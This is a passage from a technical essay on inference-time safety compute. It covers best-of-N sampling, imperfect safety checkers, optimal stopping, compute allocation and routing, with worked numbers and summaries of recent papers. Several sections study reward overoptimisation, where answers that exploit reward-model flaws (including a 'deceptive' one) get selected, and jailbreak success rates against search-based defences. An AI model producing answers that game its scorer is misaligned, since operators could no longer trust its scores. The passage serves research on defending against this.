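The theory also measures computational difficulty as the logarithm of the expected number of draws, whereas the operator pays for each draw. Going from 19 draws to 199 adds about 2.3 to the logarithm but multiplies the bill by about ten. The formula describes how behaviour changes, but the operator has to work out the cost separately.

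### How far best-of-N moves a model

Best-of-N makes a fixed number of draws, so its divergence from the default depends only on N, provided no two answers tie. Let u be the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. The best of N falls below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so its density is Nu^(N−1). The divergence is then

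$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The −1/N is the average of log u for the winning answer. If answers can tie or repeat, the formula gives an upper bound.

| Draws | KL divergence | Average percentile of the winner's score | Cost of the draws | Largest possible rise in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
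| 4 | 0.64 | 80th | 6.8 cents | 4 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94th | 27 cents | 16 times |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6th | $4.35 | 256 times |

Once N is large, each doubling of N adds only about 0.69 to the divergence. The first three extra samples raise the average score of the best sample from the 50th percentile to the 80th, the next 12 add 14 points, and the next 240 add less than six. An operator with limited compute would therefore usually do better to draw a few samples for many requests than hundreds for a few, unless those few are much more dangerous.

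The divergence is an average over all answers, so its slow growth can be falsely reassuring. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a stricter measure, the largest factor by which any single answer can become more common. For best-of-N, that factor is at most N, because the system can return only an answer it has drawn, and N draws give at most N times the original chance of drawing it. If the model produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 draws and the scorer ranks it highest, drawing 256 answers makes it appear about once in 390 replies.

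### Why an imperfect checker sets a floor

Many safety checks simply pass or reject an answer. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, and the checker passes 5% of the bad ones and all the good ones. Of every 1,000 answers, 900 good ones and five bad ones pass. If the system draws until one passes, the share of delivered answers that are bad is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90} = \frac{0.005}{0.905} \approx 0.55\%$$

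This share is the same no matter how many answers the system draws. When a bad answer passes the checker, the system stops and delivers it, just as it would a good one.

The table compares this checker with a perfect one and with a scorer that always prefers bad answers. In the table, the system must always send an answer, so if the checker rejects every draw, the user gets one of the rejected answers.

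| Draws | Bad answers, perfect checker | Bad answers, checker that passes 5% of them | Bad answers, scorer that prefers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.45% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.56% | 34% |
| 16 | practically none | 0.55% | 81% |

With the imperfect checker, almost all the benefit comes from the first three extra draws. If the system can send a prepared message when no draw passes the checker, only 0.55% of the answers it delivers are bad, even with one draw. More draws don't lower that percentage, but they make the system more useful by reducing how often users get the prepared message, from 9.5% of the time with one draw to 0.9% with two.

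Lowering the floor requires a better checker or a better model. If the checker passed only 2.5% of bad answers, the floor would fall to 0.28%. If training reduced bad answers from 10% to 1%, the floor with the original checker would be 0.05%. If 10% of answers were still bad, meeting the painkiller operator's limit of ten harmful answers per million would require a checker that passed only about nine in every 100,000 bad answers.

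A stricter checker can raise the floor. If it rejected half of the good answers while still passing 5% of the bad ones, 1.1% of delivered answers would be bad, because fewer good answers would get through. Strictness helps only if it removes a larger share of the bad answers than of the good ones.

### When more draws make answers worse

A pass-or-fail checker treats every answer that passes alike, but best-of-N looks for the highest score, and this makes its mistakes more dangerous. Suppose 10% of answers are bad in ordinary ways that the scorer recognises, and one in 1,000 is bad in a way that earns it a higher score than any good answer. The chance of returning a bad answer is then

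$$0.1^N + 1 - 0.999^N$$

With one draw this is 10.1%. It falls to a minimum of 0.4% with three draws, then climbs to 1.6% with 16 and 23% with 256. The early draws remove ordinary mistakes, but later ones mostly add chances to hit the flaw in the scorer.

This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) is often cited for the characteristic pattern in which true quality rises with N and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. More recent papers study where true quality starts to fall and whether a different selection rule can prevent the decline.

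Huang and colleagues measure regret, the gap in true quality between the chosen answers and those of some better model. For rewards between zero and one, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

C is large when the model rarely produces the answers that the better model would give. ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary answers. Drawing more answers reduces C/N because they are more likely to include a good one. But it increases √N·ε because selection favours answers on which the reward model may be badly wrong. Best-of-N can make an answer N times as common, which in the worst case multiplies the typical error by √N.

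With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, C/N and √N·ε are equal at about 22 draws, where each is about 0.046. With 256 draws, C/N falls to 0.004 but √N·ε rises to 0.16. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts. Huang and colleagues also prove that no choice of N guarantees that best-of-N's regret will be below roughly ε^(2/3), which is 0.046 here. The theoretical minimum for any method is nearer 0.01.

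They propose a method that reaches this minimum, up to a constant. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, gives answers below the threshold no weight, and then chooses one by rejection sampling. Because the weights grow linearly rather than exponentially, an extreme score has limited influence. A separate setting controls how strongly the method limits that influence, so the operator can increase N without losing the guarantee.

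Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 samples. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single ordinary answer.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
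| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, thousands of extra answers made best-of-N worse than no search. Changing the reward model shifted best-of-N's score by almost 19 points, while changing the selection rule shifted scores by at most 6.5. An operator with a poor reward model should probably improve it first. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned its caution setting but kept best-of-N at 8,192 answers, where overoptimisation is likely to be severe. Many of the differences across their full set of tasks were not statistically significant.

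### Is best-of-N good enough if N is right?

Sriraman and Block think the case against best-of-N depends on how researchers measure success. People often train reward models by comparing pairs of answers, so the exact scores may mean little. Doubling every score would change the average squared error without changing which answer wins. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the reward model misranks a pair of ordinary answers, and how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that draws and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor.

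This argument is strong for ordinary helpfulness but weaker for safety, because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a lethal one each as one loss. If one reply in 1,000 does $1,000 of harm, it lowers the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the average harm is $1 per reply. A safety budget is meant to prevent these rare replies. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that rare answers with extreme rewards barely affect the win rate, and that this is why best-of-N is optimal by their measure.

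Overoptimisation still occurs in their model when N is too high, so they also propose a variant that draws N answers and picks one at random from the top N/M. With N = 256 and M = 16, it picks from the top 16. Any answer becomes at most M times as likely as in a single draw, however large N is. In the example with one deceptive answer in 1,000, the variant would return a deceptive answer at most 1.6% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary best-of-256.

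The operator still has to choose M. An operator who knew that 16 was the right number could draw only 16 answers and get similar results with a sixteenth of the computation. The variant mainly protects against drawing too many answers, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where that protection is unnecessary.

### Deciding when to distrust a high score

The right amount of caution may differ from one request to the next. Hsu and colleagues propose setting it according to how the scores are distributed near the maximum. They describe this distribution with a number κ, where the share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The share within 0.1 of the maximum is therefore about 1% when κ is 0.5 and 32% when κ is 2.

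If top scores are rare, which Hsu and colleagues call a light tail, the system has to select aggressively for them to find the best answers. If many answers score near the top (a heavy tail), picking the very highest score helps less, and errors in the reward model are more likely to determine which answer is chosen.

Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ from the highest scores in each batch and calculates α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value. It then gives an answer with score r the weight

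$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The setting λ controls how strongly an answer's score affects its weight. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential in the score, as in Ortega and Braun's formula. At α = 2, it grows linearly with the score. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.8 times under linear weights.

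Hsu and colleagues tested the method with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a smaller model on general instructions. They drew between one and 1,024 answers per request and used four reward models. At high N, the true quality of best-of-N's answers often fell while their reward-model scores kept rising. The straight-line method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher quality than the straight-line method, also without the decline.

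Its main weakness for a deployed system is that it needs many draws. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50. At 1.7 cents each, 50 painkiller answers cost 85 cents, so an operator who can afford only 4 or 16 draws would have little evidence for choosing how much caution to apply.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, judge each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on the AI system's ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those in its training data, so the system subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score. To be chosen, an answer has to be both highly rated and reasonably familiar. The extra calculation takes about as much computation as running the reward model once more on each answer.

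In one of their examples, the task is to find how much more laundry Raymond does than David. Sarah does 400 pounds, which is four times David's amount, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference is 100 pounds. The reward model ranked a long, carefully numbered answer of 50 first out of 1,000. After the familiarity penalty, it ranked 996th.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 draws. The table lists the highest accuracy reached at any number of draws, then the accuracy at 512.

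| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with familiarity penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K answers, yet it helped on all three sets. On the two harder sets, the system did best when it chose the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. The reward model was evidently so unreliable there that using its scores was worse than not judging quality at all.

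Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they tested only reasoning tasks. Familiar answers to mathematics questions tend to be correct when the model is fairly good at mathematics, but a familiar answer to a dangerous request is safe only if the model usually handles such requests safely. The penalty could also count against a careful answer to an unusual medical question because the network had seen few like it.

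### Putting a limit on harm

A single score can hide the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harmfulness, c. Its method, LARA, ranks answers by r − λc, where λ is the weight given to harm. The table applies this ranking to the painkiller answers, using invented scores.

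| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 2.0 | 1.5 | **2.0** | 1.10 | −1.0 |
| Limit and emergency contact | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | **1.28** | 1.0 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | **1.5** |

If harm carries no penalty, the system favors high-reward answers however harmful they are. If the penalty is too high, the system refuses. LARA finds a penalty between these extremes by starting from a limit on average harm. It adds this limit to the same kind of problem that Ortega and Braun solve, in which the system gains reward but is penalized for diverging from the default. The solution multiplies each answer's default probability by an exponential of r − λc, where r is the answer's reward, c is its harm, and λ is the size of the penalty on harm. Raising λ never increases average harm, so a computer can find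 the right value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, using a small set of sample requests with several answers to each.

Here the operator sets a limit on harm and the calculation gives the price of harm, whereas in the stopping rule the operator set the price and the calculation gave the remaining risk. Starting from a limit makes it easier to add a safety margin, because the operator can choose one below the highest level of harm it would accept.

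Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion parameters, using BeaverTails, a dataset for studying harmful answers. Best-of-N exceeded the harm limit when λ was below the calculated value. Above that value, it met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. For Llama, the calculated value was 0.6. Separate models scored answers to 1,024 test requests for helpfulness and harm. Best-of-N with this value balanced the two better than any other method tested that left the main model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model with a safety limit, did better.

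A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave similar ratings to answers produced with λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was rating helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, citing a correlation of 0.73 between its two ratings, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges. That is plausible, but the measured improvement may also be partly due to the specialised judges rating harm similarly to the scoring models. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle the question.

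The limit applies to average harm, so a few very dangerous answers can remain if most others have low harm scores. It also relies on a learned harm score. In best-of-N, r − λc is another reward model, and a high N can exploit its errors as before. Because real requests may differ from the sample, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamplings of the sample requests and using a value near the top of the resulting range.

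The mathematical guarantee covers the exponentially weighted solution, which best-of-N only approximates. In the tests, best-of-N still stayed within the limit with the calculated λ, but its harm level depends on N as well as λ. An operator who changes the number of draws to save money should measure the harm again, even if λ stays the same.

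## When should a system stop searching, and which requests deserve more?

Best-of-N fixes the number of draws before the system has scored any answers. If the first answer is excellent, the remaining draws waste computation, and if all N are poor, the system stops anyway. A system that checks each score before deciding whether to draw again can avoid both mistakes.

### Pandora's box

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a search problem known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes with prizes inside, knowing how likely each prize value is and what each box costs to open. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this problem to language models. Each answer is a box, its score is the prize, and the computation used to generate it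 is the cost of opening the box.

If all the boxes are alike, the best rule is to keep drawing until the best score so far reaches a threshold G, defined by

$$E\left[\max(v - G,\ 0)\right] = c$$

where v is the score of the next draw and c is its cost, measured on the same scale. When the best score so far is below G, another draw gains more than it costs on average. Above G, it gains less. Simon's house seller needed an aspiration level but had no way to calculate one, and this equation supplies it. Earlier spending doesn't affect G, so an unlucky run of draws is no reason to settle for less.

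Suppose scores are spread evenly between zero and one. The expected gain over G from one draw is (1 − G)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

$$G = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With c = 0.02, G is 0.8. One answer in five reaches 0.8, so the system makes five draws on average. The accepted answer scores 0.9 on average, and subtracting c for each draw, 0.1 in total, leaves a net value of 0.8. The net value equals G for any distribution of scores, because the average amount by which the accepted answer exceeds G equals c times the average number of draws.

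With a fixed N, the net value is N/(N+1) − 0.02N, which peaks at about 0.74 when N = 6. Best-of-N would need nine draws to match the average score of 0.9 that the stopping rule reaches with five. For the painkiller answer, where a draw costs 1.7 cents, a cost of 0.02 per draw means the operator values the difference between the worst and best possible answers at 85 cents.

Weitzman's full rule also covers boxes that differ. The searcher calculates a threshold for each box and opens the one with the highest threshold first. An operator choosing between GPT-6 Astra and the far cheaper GPT-6 Luna can draw from either as often as it likes, so it should use only the model with the higher threshold. If Astra's threshold is 0.8 and Luna's scores are spread evenly between zero and 0.7, Luna's threshold is 0.68 and the operator should use Astra. If Luna's scores are spread evenly up to 0.9 instead,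 its threshold is 0.88 and the operator should use Luna alone, which takes 47 draws on average. That plan makes sense only if the scorer stays reliable over so many draws and the user can wait for them.

### Learning the threshold along the way

G depends on how the model's answers to the particular request tend to score, which Kalayci and colleagues estimate during generation. Their program fits a curve to the scores above the median and sets the threshold at the high end of the range that is still plausible. It therefore keeps drawing answers while it has few scores, and the threshold settles as more come in.

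Reward-model scores also mean different things for different requests, so the program converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the answer. An answer at the estimated 99th percentile for its request is assigned a 100% chance, and one that scores a point lower is assigned 54%.

Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models, using 960 stored answers for each combination. The adaptive program matched the quality of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer generations, and saved most when the quality target was strict. When both methods used the same average number of generations, the adaptive program won more than 54% of comparisons at most of the cost settings, counting ties as half.

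That advantage is modest, and the same reward model both guides the search and scores the results. The experiment shows how to reach a high score with less computation, which helps with safety only as far as high scores correlate with safe answers. Fewer draws do leave less room for overoptimisation.

### What is lost when draws run in parallel

Under the stopping rule, the system has to check each answer before generating the next, so the draws must run in sequence. At three seconds per answer, five draws in sequence take 15 seconds, while six in parallel take about three. About 11% of requests would need more than ten draws, and those users would wait over half a minute.

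Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, propose a compromise with at most two batches. The system draws a first batch in parallel, looks at the best score and the time taken, and then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. If the best score so far is u, the expected gain from N more draws is

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

when scores are spread evenly. The table applies this to the example with c = 0.02, ignoring any cost of waiting and assuming that each batch takes three seconds.

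| Method | Average draws | Net value | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at once | 6 | 0.74 | 3 seconds |
| Three at once, then a second batch if needed | 5.4 | 0.77 | 4.5 seconds |
| One at a time | 5 | 0.80 | 15 seconds |

The second batch recovers about half of what the parallel method loses, for an extra 1.5 seconds on average.

The threshold for stopping falls if there is a penalty for waiting. In the example, the system stops after the first batch if its best score is at least 0.80. If waiting for a second batch takes another 0.05 off the score, the threshold drops to about 0.70. If the server is running at half speed and the penalty is 0.10, the threshold drops to about 0.65. The system can make this adjustment without monitoring the server, because a slow first batch usually means that the second will be slow too.

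Jacobson and colleagues simulated the method with stored scores from 24 combinations of model, reward model and prompt set. A system that drew one answer at a time could in theory match the quality of best-of-40 with 48.75% fewer generations. Drawing answers in two batches saved 25% when the system knew the true distribution of scores, but only 10.1% when it had to estimate the distribution from the first batch. Batching therefore reduced the savings by about 24 percentage points, and having to estimate the distribution reduced them by about 15 more.

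When each second of waiting was counted as equal to 100 generations, the savings depended on how much longer large batches take. The method saved nothing when batch size had no effect on time, 2.6% when half of the time for a typical batch depended on its size, and 28.2% when time was proportional to size. In the last case, splitting the work into two batches adds no time by itself. The simulated conditions favoured the method, because delays varied widely and the first delay perfectly predicted the second.

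Jacobson and colleagues point out that the quality of users' answers would depend on how busy the server was. This matters more if the score measures safety, because the system would accept riskier answers at busy times, and an operator who had measured the safety margin on a quiet server would overestimate it. A minimum threshold that applies regardless of delay would prevent this but make waits longer.

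### Why elaborate search can do worse

Unlike best-of-N, which scores only finished answers, tree search scores partial ones, so it can abandon a bad answer early and spend the computation on a better one. In beam search, for example, the system considers several possible next tokens at each step, scores the resulting texts, and extends only the best few. Such methods often beat best-of-N on reasoning problems.

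Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which also looks ahead before choosing a step, did worse on safety than best-of-N when *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them against a strong known attack. The attack targeted Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and a safety model with 1 billion parameters did the scoring. With about 90 trillion operations per request, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

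The computation spent on scoring explains much of the difference. Best-of-N calls the reward model once per answer, but tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. By the rule of two operations per parameter, the large model needs 16 billion operations to write a token, and the small one needs at least 2 billion to score a candidate. Scoring eight candidates for each token therefore takes at least as much computation as writing the token. When Qiu and colleagues let beam search consider four continuations instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation rose from 122 trillion operations to 320 trillion. On reasoning tasks, a system can also take a majority vote among the final answers of several attempts, a check that needs little computation and isn't available for safety.

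Their remedy is a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. They trained it to imitate the original safety model on 4 million scored pieces of text, and most of its predictions were within one point of the original's scores on a scale from −10 to 10. The search ignores any token that never appeared in the training data, because its score would be meaningless. It also reuses intermediate results that several candidates share.

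The next table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests. All the defences had the same compute budget.

| Defence | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to bring attack success down to about 40%, while best-of-N needed about 190 trillion. SAFFRON-1 is clearly more efficient, but 40% is still far too high for a deployed system. The model also wrote at most 32 tokens per answer. Both test sets contain only harmful requests, so we can't tell from these rates whether the search makes the model refuse harmless ones.

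Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of candidate texts that the search keeps. Attack success fell from 82.7% with one candidate to 66.7% with four, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64. Each doubling lowered it by about eight percentage points on average. This decline is much slower than the exponential one in the stopping-rule model.

The difference changes how an operator should respond to prices. If each doubling of the width N removes b from the attack success rate, and cost is proportional to width, the total cost is H(a − b log₂ N) + cN, where a is the success rate at width one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

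$$N^* = \frac{bH}{c\ln 2}$$

If the price c doubles, the best width halves, so total spending, cN\*, stays the same and attack success rises by eight points. But in the exponential model, keeping spending constant was a serious mistake. An operator therefore has to measure how attack success changes with width in its own system before deciding how to adjust safety compute when the price rises.

### Dividing a fixed budget among requests

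An operator with a fixed amount of hardware has to divide computation among requests. If the last unit of computation spent on one request prevents more harm than the last unit spent on another, moving some from the second request to the first reduces total harm. In the best division, the last unit therefore prevents the same amount of harm on every request, except those so safe that even the first unit would prevent less.

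Take several types of request. There are nᵢ requests of type i, each leads to harm Hᵢ with probability pᵢ if the operator spends nothing, and t units of compute multiply that probability by e^(−kᵢt). The operator minimises total expected harm while using exactly T units. With a multiplier λ for the budget, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_i n_i p_i H_i e^{-k_i t_i} + \lambda\left(\sum_i n_i t_i - T\right)$$

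Setting the derivative with respect to each tᵢ to zero gives

$$k_i p_i H_i e^{-k_i t_i} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\ln\frac{k_i p_i H_i}{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side of the first equation is the harm that one more unit of compute would prevent, and it is the same for every type of request. The second equation is the earlier stopping rule with λ in place of the price of compute, so a shortage of hardware has the same effect as a higher price.

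Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests are routine, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and 100 are borderline, with a 1 in 100 chance. Harm costs $1,000 in either case, k is 1 per thousand tokens, and the operator can use an average of 1,000 safety tokens per request. If every request gets 1,000 tokens, the expected harm per 1,000 requests is $401.

Under the equal-value rule, borderline requests get about 4,600 more tokens than routine ones (ln(100) ≈ 4.6, in thousands). To stay within the total, routine requests get 540 tokens and borderline ones 5,140. Expected harm falls to $58 with no extra compute, and both types have the same risk of 58 in a million. λ is 5.8 cents per thousand tokens. If the operator can buy more compute at one cent per thousand tokens, the budget is too small, and the best average is about 2,760 tokens per request.

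Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the same idea to accuracy. They first measured how often a model answered each practice question correctly by majority vote over 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. For a given λ, each question gets the number of samples that maximises accuracy minus λ times the compute used. Raising λ never increases total compute, so a search can find the value that fits the budget. They then trained a small classifier to predict the right number of samples from features that take little compute to obtain, such as the question's length and the model's uncertainty on a single pass.

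On competition mathematics, with an average budget of three samples per question, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51.7% to 57.5%. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the fixed allocation could use only two samples per question without exceeding the budget, and a vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement. Random allocation used almost all of the budget and reached 53.4%, so the gain from choosing questions well is closer to four points. Knowing each question's accuracy curve perfectly would have raised accuracy to 58.6%.

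When returns don't diminish, there isn't always a λ that gives an exactly optimal allocation, though Zhai and colleagues say there is. In the newspaper company's planning problem, any λ low enough to make planning worthwhile in both of the first two cities also makes it worthwhile in the third, so no single λ produces the best five-hour plan, which leaves the third city out. With thousands of requests and small steps between budget levels, the loss is usually minor.

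The allocation that maximised accuracy gave one sample each to easy questions and to the hardest ones, because extra samples helped with neither, and divided the rest among questions of medium difficulty. If more computation can't make an answer to a dangerous request safe, a system can likewise use little on it, but it must then refuse, send a prepared message or pass the request to a person.

### Difficulty and stakes

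A router is a program that sends some requests to a process that uses little computation and others to one that uses more. A cascade makes a similar choice after running a check that uses little computation. Routers are usually built to save money by using the large model only when the small one would do poorly.

A system can also choose at each step of an answer whether to spend more computation. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), a small model drafts each reasoning step, and the system keeps the draft if its score clears a threshold. Otherwise a larger model writes the step. This reduced waiting time by up to 28% on mathematics and science questions.

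Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that "a production router is also a safety policy", since it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request receives. They describe an assistant that gets three requests. The first is to rewrite a meeting note, which a small model can handle. The second asks for a supplier's current return policy, which requires an up-to-date document. The third asks whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. This may need an authorisation check and a person's approval, even if the reply is easy to write.

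A request's difficulty can be a poor guide to its stakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Luna gets 30% of hard puzzles wrong and Astra 10%, and that each wrong answer costs the user five cents. Using Astra then prevents an average of one cent of harm per puzzle but costs almost 1.7 cents more. On account actions, Luna makes a mistake only 2% of the time and Astra 0.5%, but each mistake costs $500, so using Astra prevents an average of $7.50 of harm per action. Routing based only on difficulty would get both cases wrong by sending the puzzles to Astra and the account actions to Luna.

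In the equal-value formula, H represents the stakes, and p and k represent the difficulty. If mistakes on one type of request are 100 times as harmful as mistakes on another, and the two types are otherwise the same, the first gets 4.6/k more units of compute and ends up with a hundredth of the risk of a mistake.

Abbas and colleagues score a whole system by the value it delivers minus all its costs:

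$$U - \left(C_{\text{inference}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_j p_j L_j\right)$$

Here U is the dollar value of correctly completed requests, and the sum covers failures whose losses can be priced, each with probability pⱼ and loss Lⱼ. The formula subtracts costs instead of dividing by them because a system can achieve a high ratio by doing very little at low cost. If each correct answer is worth a dollar, a system that completes 20% of requests at one cent per request has a ratio of 20, while one that completes 90% at ten cents per request has a ratio of 9. But the first delivers 19 cents of net value per request and the second delivers 80 cents.

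Abbas and colleagues leave severe failures, such as a dangerous clinical error, out of the sum. They give each one a maximum probability, which no savings elsewhere can justify exceeding. As with LARA's limit on harm, the operator can set this maximum low enough to leave a safety margin.

Such a limit can conflict with the equal-value rule. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose the operator allows at most ten harmful answers per million borderline requests. Each borderline request now needs 6,910 tokens, which leaves 340 for each routine one. Total expected harm rises from $58 to $65, because the limit takes compute from routine requests, where it would have prevented more harm by the $1,000 measure. The limit is still reasonable if the operator thinks $1,000 badly understates the harm from a borderline request.

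RADE is a conceptual framework, so it does not show how well a real router could judge the stakes of a request. The wording may not reveal them, as with the painkiller question. Abbas and colleagues therefore want the system to be able to move a request to a path that uses more computation after generation has begun, for instance when documents conflict or a checker returns an uncertain result. They also count spare capacity as part of the safety margin, because a system near the limit of its hardware may switch off a checker or shorten the text that the model reads when traffic is heavy.

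### Choosing N from past traffic

Many operators will still use one fixed N, and they can't choose it by watching the reward model's score, which keeps rising even when true quality falls. Testing every N on live traffic would be expensive and might expose users to worse answers. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the result of using each N from records an operator may already have. Each record contains a request, one ordinary answer and a measure of that answer's quality.

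Best-of-N multiplies an answer's frequency by Nu^(N−1), where u is again the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score lower. With N = 4, an answer at the 50th percentile becomes half as common and one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common. The operator can estimate quality under best-of-4 by weighting each logged result by this factor and taking the average. To find u, the operator draws extra answers to the same request and counts how many score lower, without judging whether they are correct. The same extra answers can be used for every N.

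The estimates become less certain as N grows, because nearly all the weight falls on the few logged answers with top scores. At N = 256, a log of 3,973 mathematics questions was equivalent to only about 25 useful records. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by adding a model that predicts answer quality and using the log to correct the model's errors.

Value Maximization and Safe Improvement are two proposed ways to choose N. Value Maximization picks the N with the highest estimated quality. Safe Improvement calculates a cautious lower limit for how much each N improves on a single answer, then picks the N with the highest limit. If no limit is above zero, it stays with one answer. With a large enough log, Safe Improvement should do worse than a single answer at most 5% of the time.

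One of their tests paired Qwen3.5-4B with a weak reward model called OASST. The best N was 1, so every extra draw was wasted or harmful. The table summarises 100 repetitions on GSM8K.

| Rule | Typical N chosen | Average change in accuracy | Repetitions worse than a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draw 256 | 256 | −1.50 points | 100% |
| Value Maximization | 64 | −0.82 points | 73% |
| Safe Improvement | 1 | −0.19 points | 14% |

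Safe Improvement avoided most of the damage, but it still did worse than a single answer 14% of the time, well above the guaranteed maximum of 5%. The log was too small to give reliable limits at the largest values of N. A version without the quality-predicting model had wider limits and did worse than a single answer only 1% of the time.

Caution can also reduce the gain in accuracy. With a stronger reward model called Skywork, 256 draws raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.1 points. Safe Improvement gained 2.2 of those points, and the version with wider limits gained only 0.4. The same language model needed one draw with one reward model and benefited from hundreds with another, so an operator who replaces the reward model has to choose the number of draws again.

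Schweisthal and colleagues measured average accuracy, and a few thousand records contain enough successes and failures to estimate that. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, a log of 3,973 records would probably contain none, and an operator could not learn which N makes dangerous answers rarer, however the records were weighted. The operator could still follow the logic of Safe Improvement and keep N at 1 until tests on borderline requests show that more draws reduce harm.

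## Does a model behave more safely when it thinks longer?

An operator can spend extra computation on having the model reason longer before a single answer, instead of on generating more answers. This reasoning text, called the model's chain of thought, makes the answer safer only if the model uses it to work out what the rules require, and that depends on how its developer trained it.

### Training a model to reason about rules

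OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces many safety failures to two causes. Models had to answer immediately, without reasoning through borderline cases. They also had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, because developers used the written rules only to produce the labels.

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then shows this model a request and the relevant rules, and saves the model's reasoning and answer. A reward model that is given the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the rules from the saved requests and trains the model on what remains, so the model learns to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve the reasoning, with scores from the same reward model.

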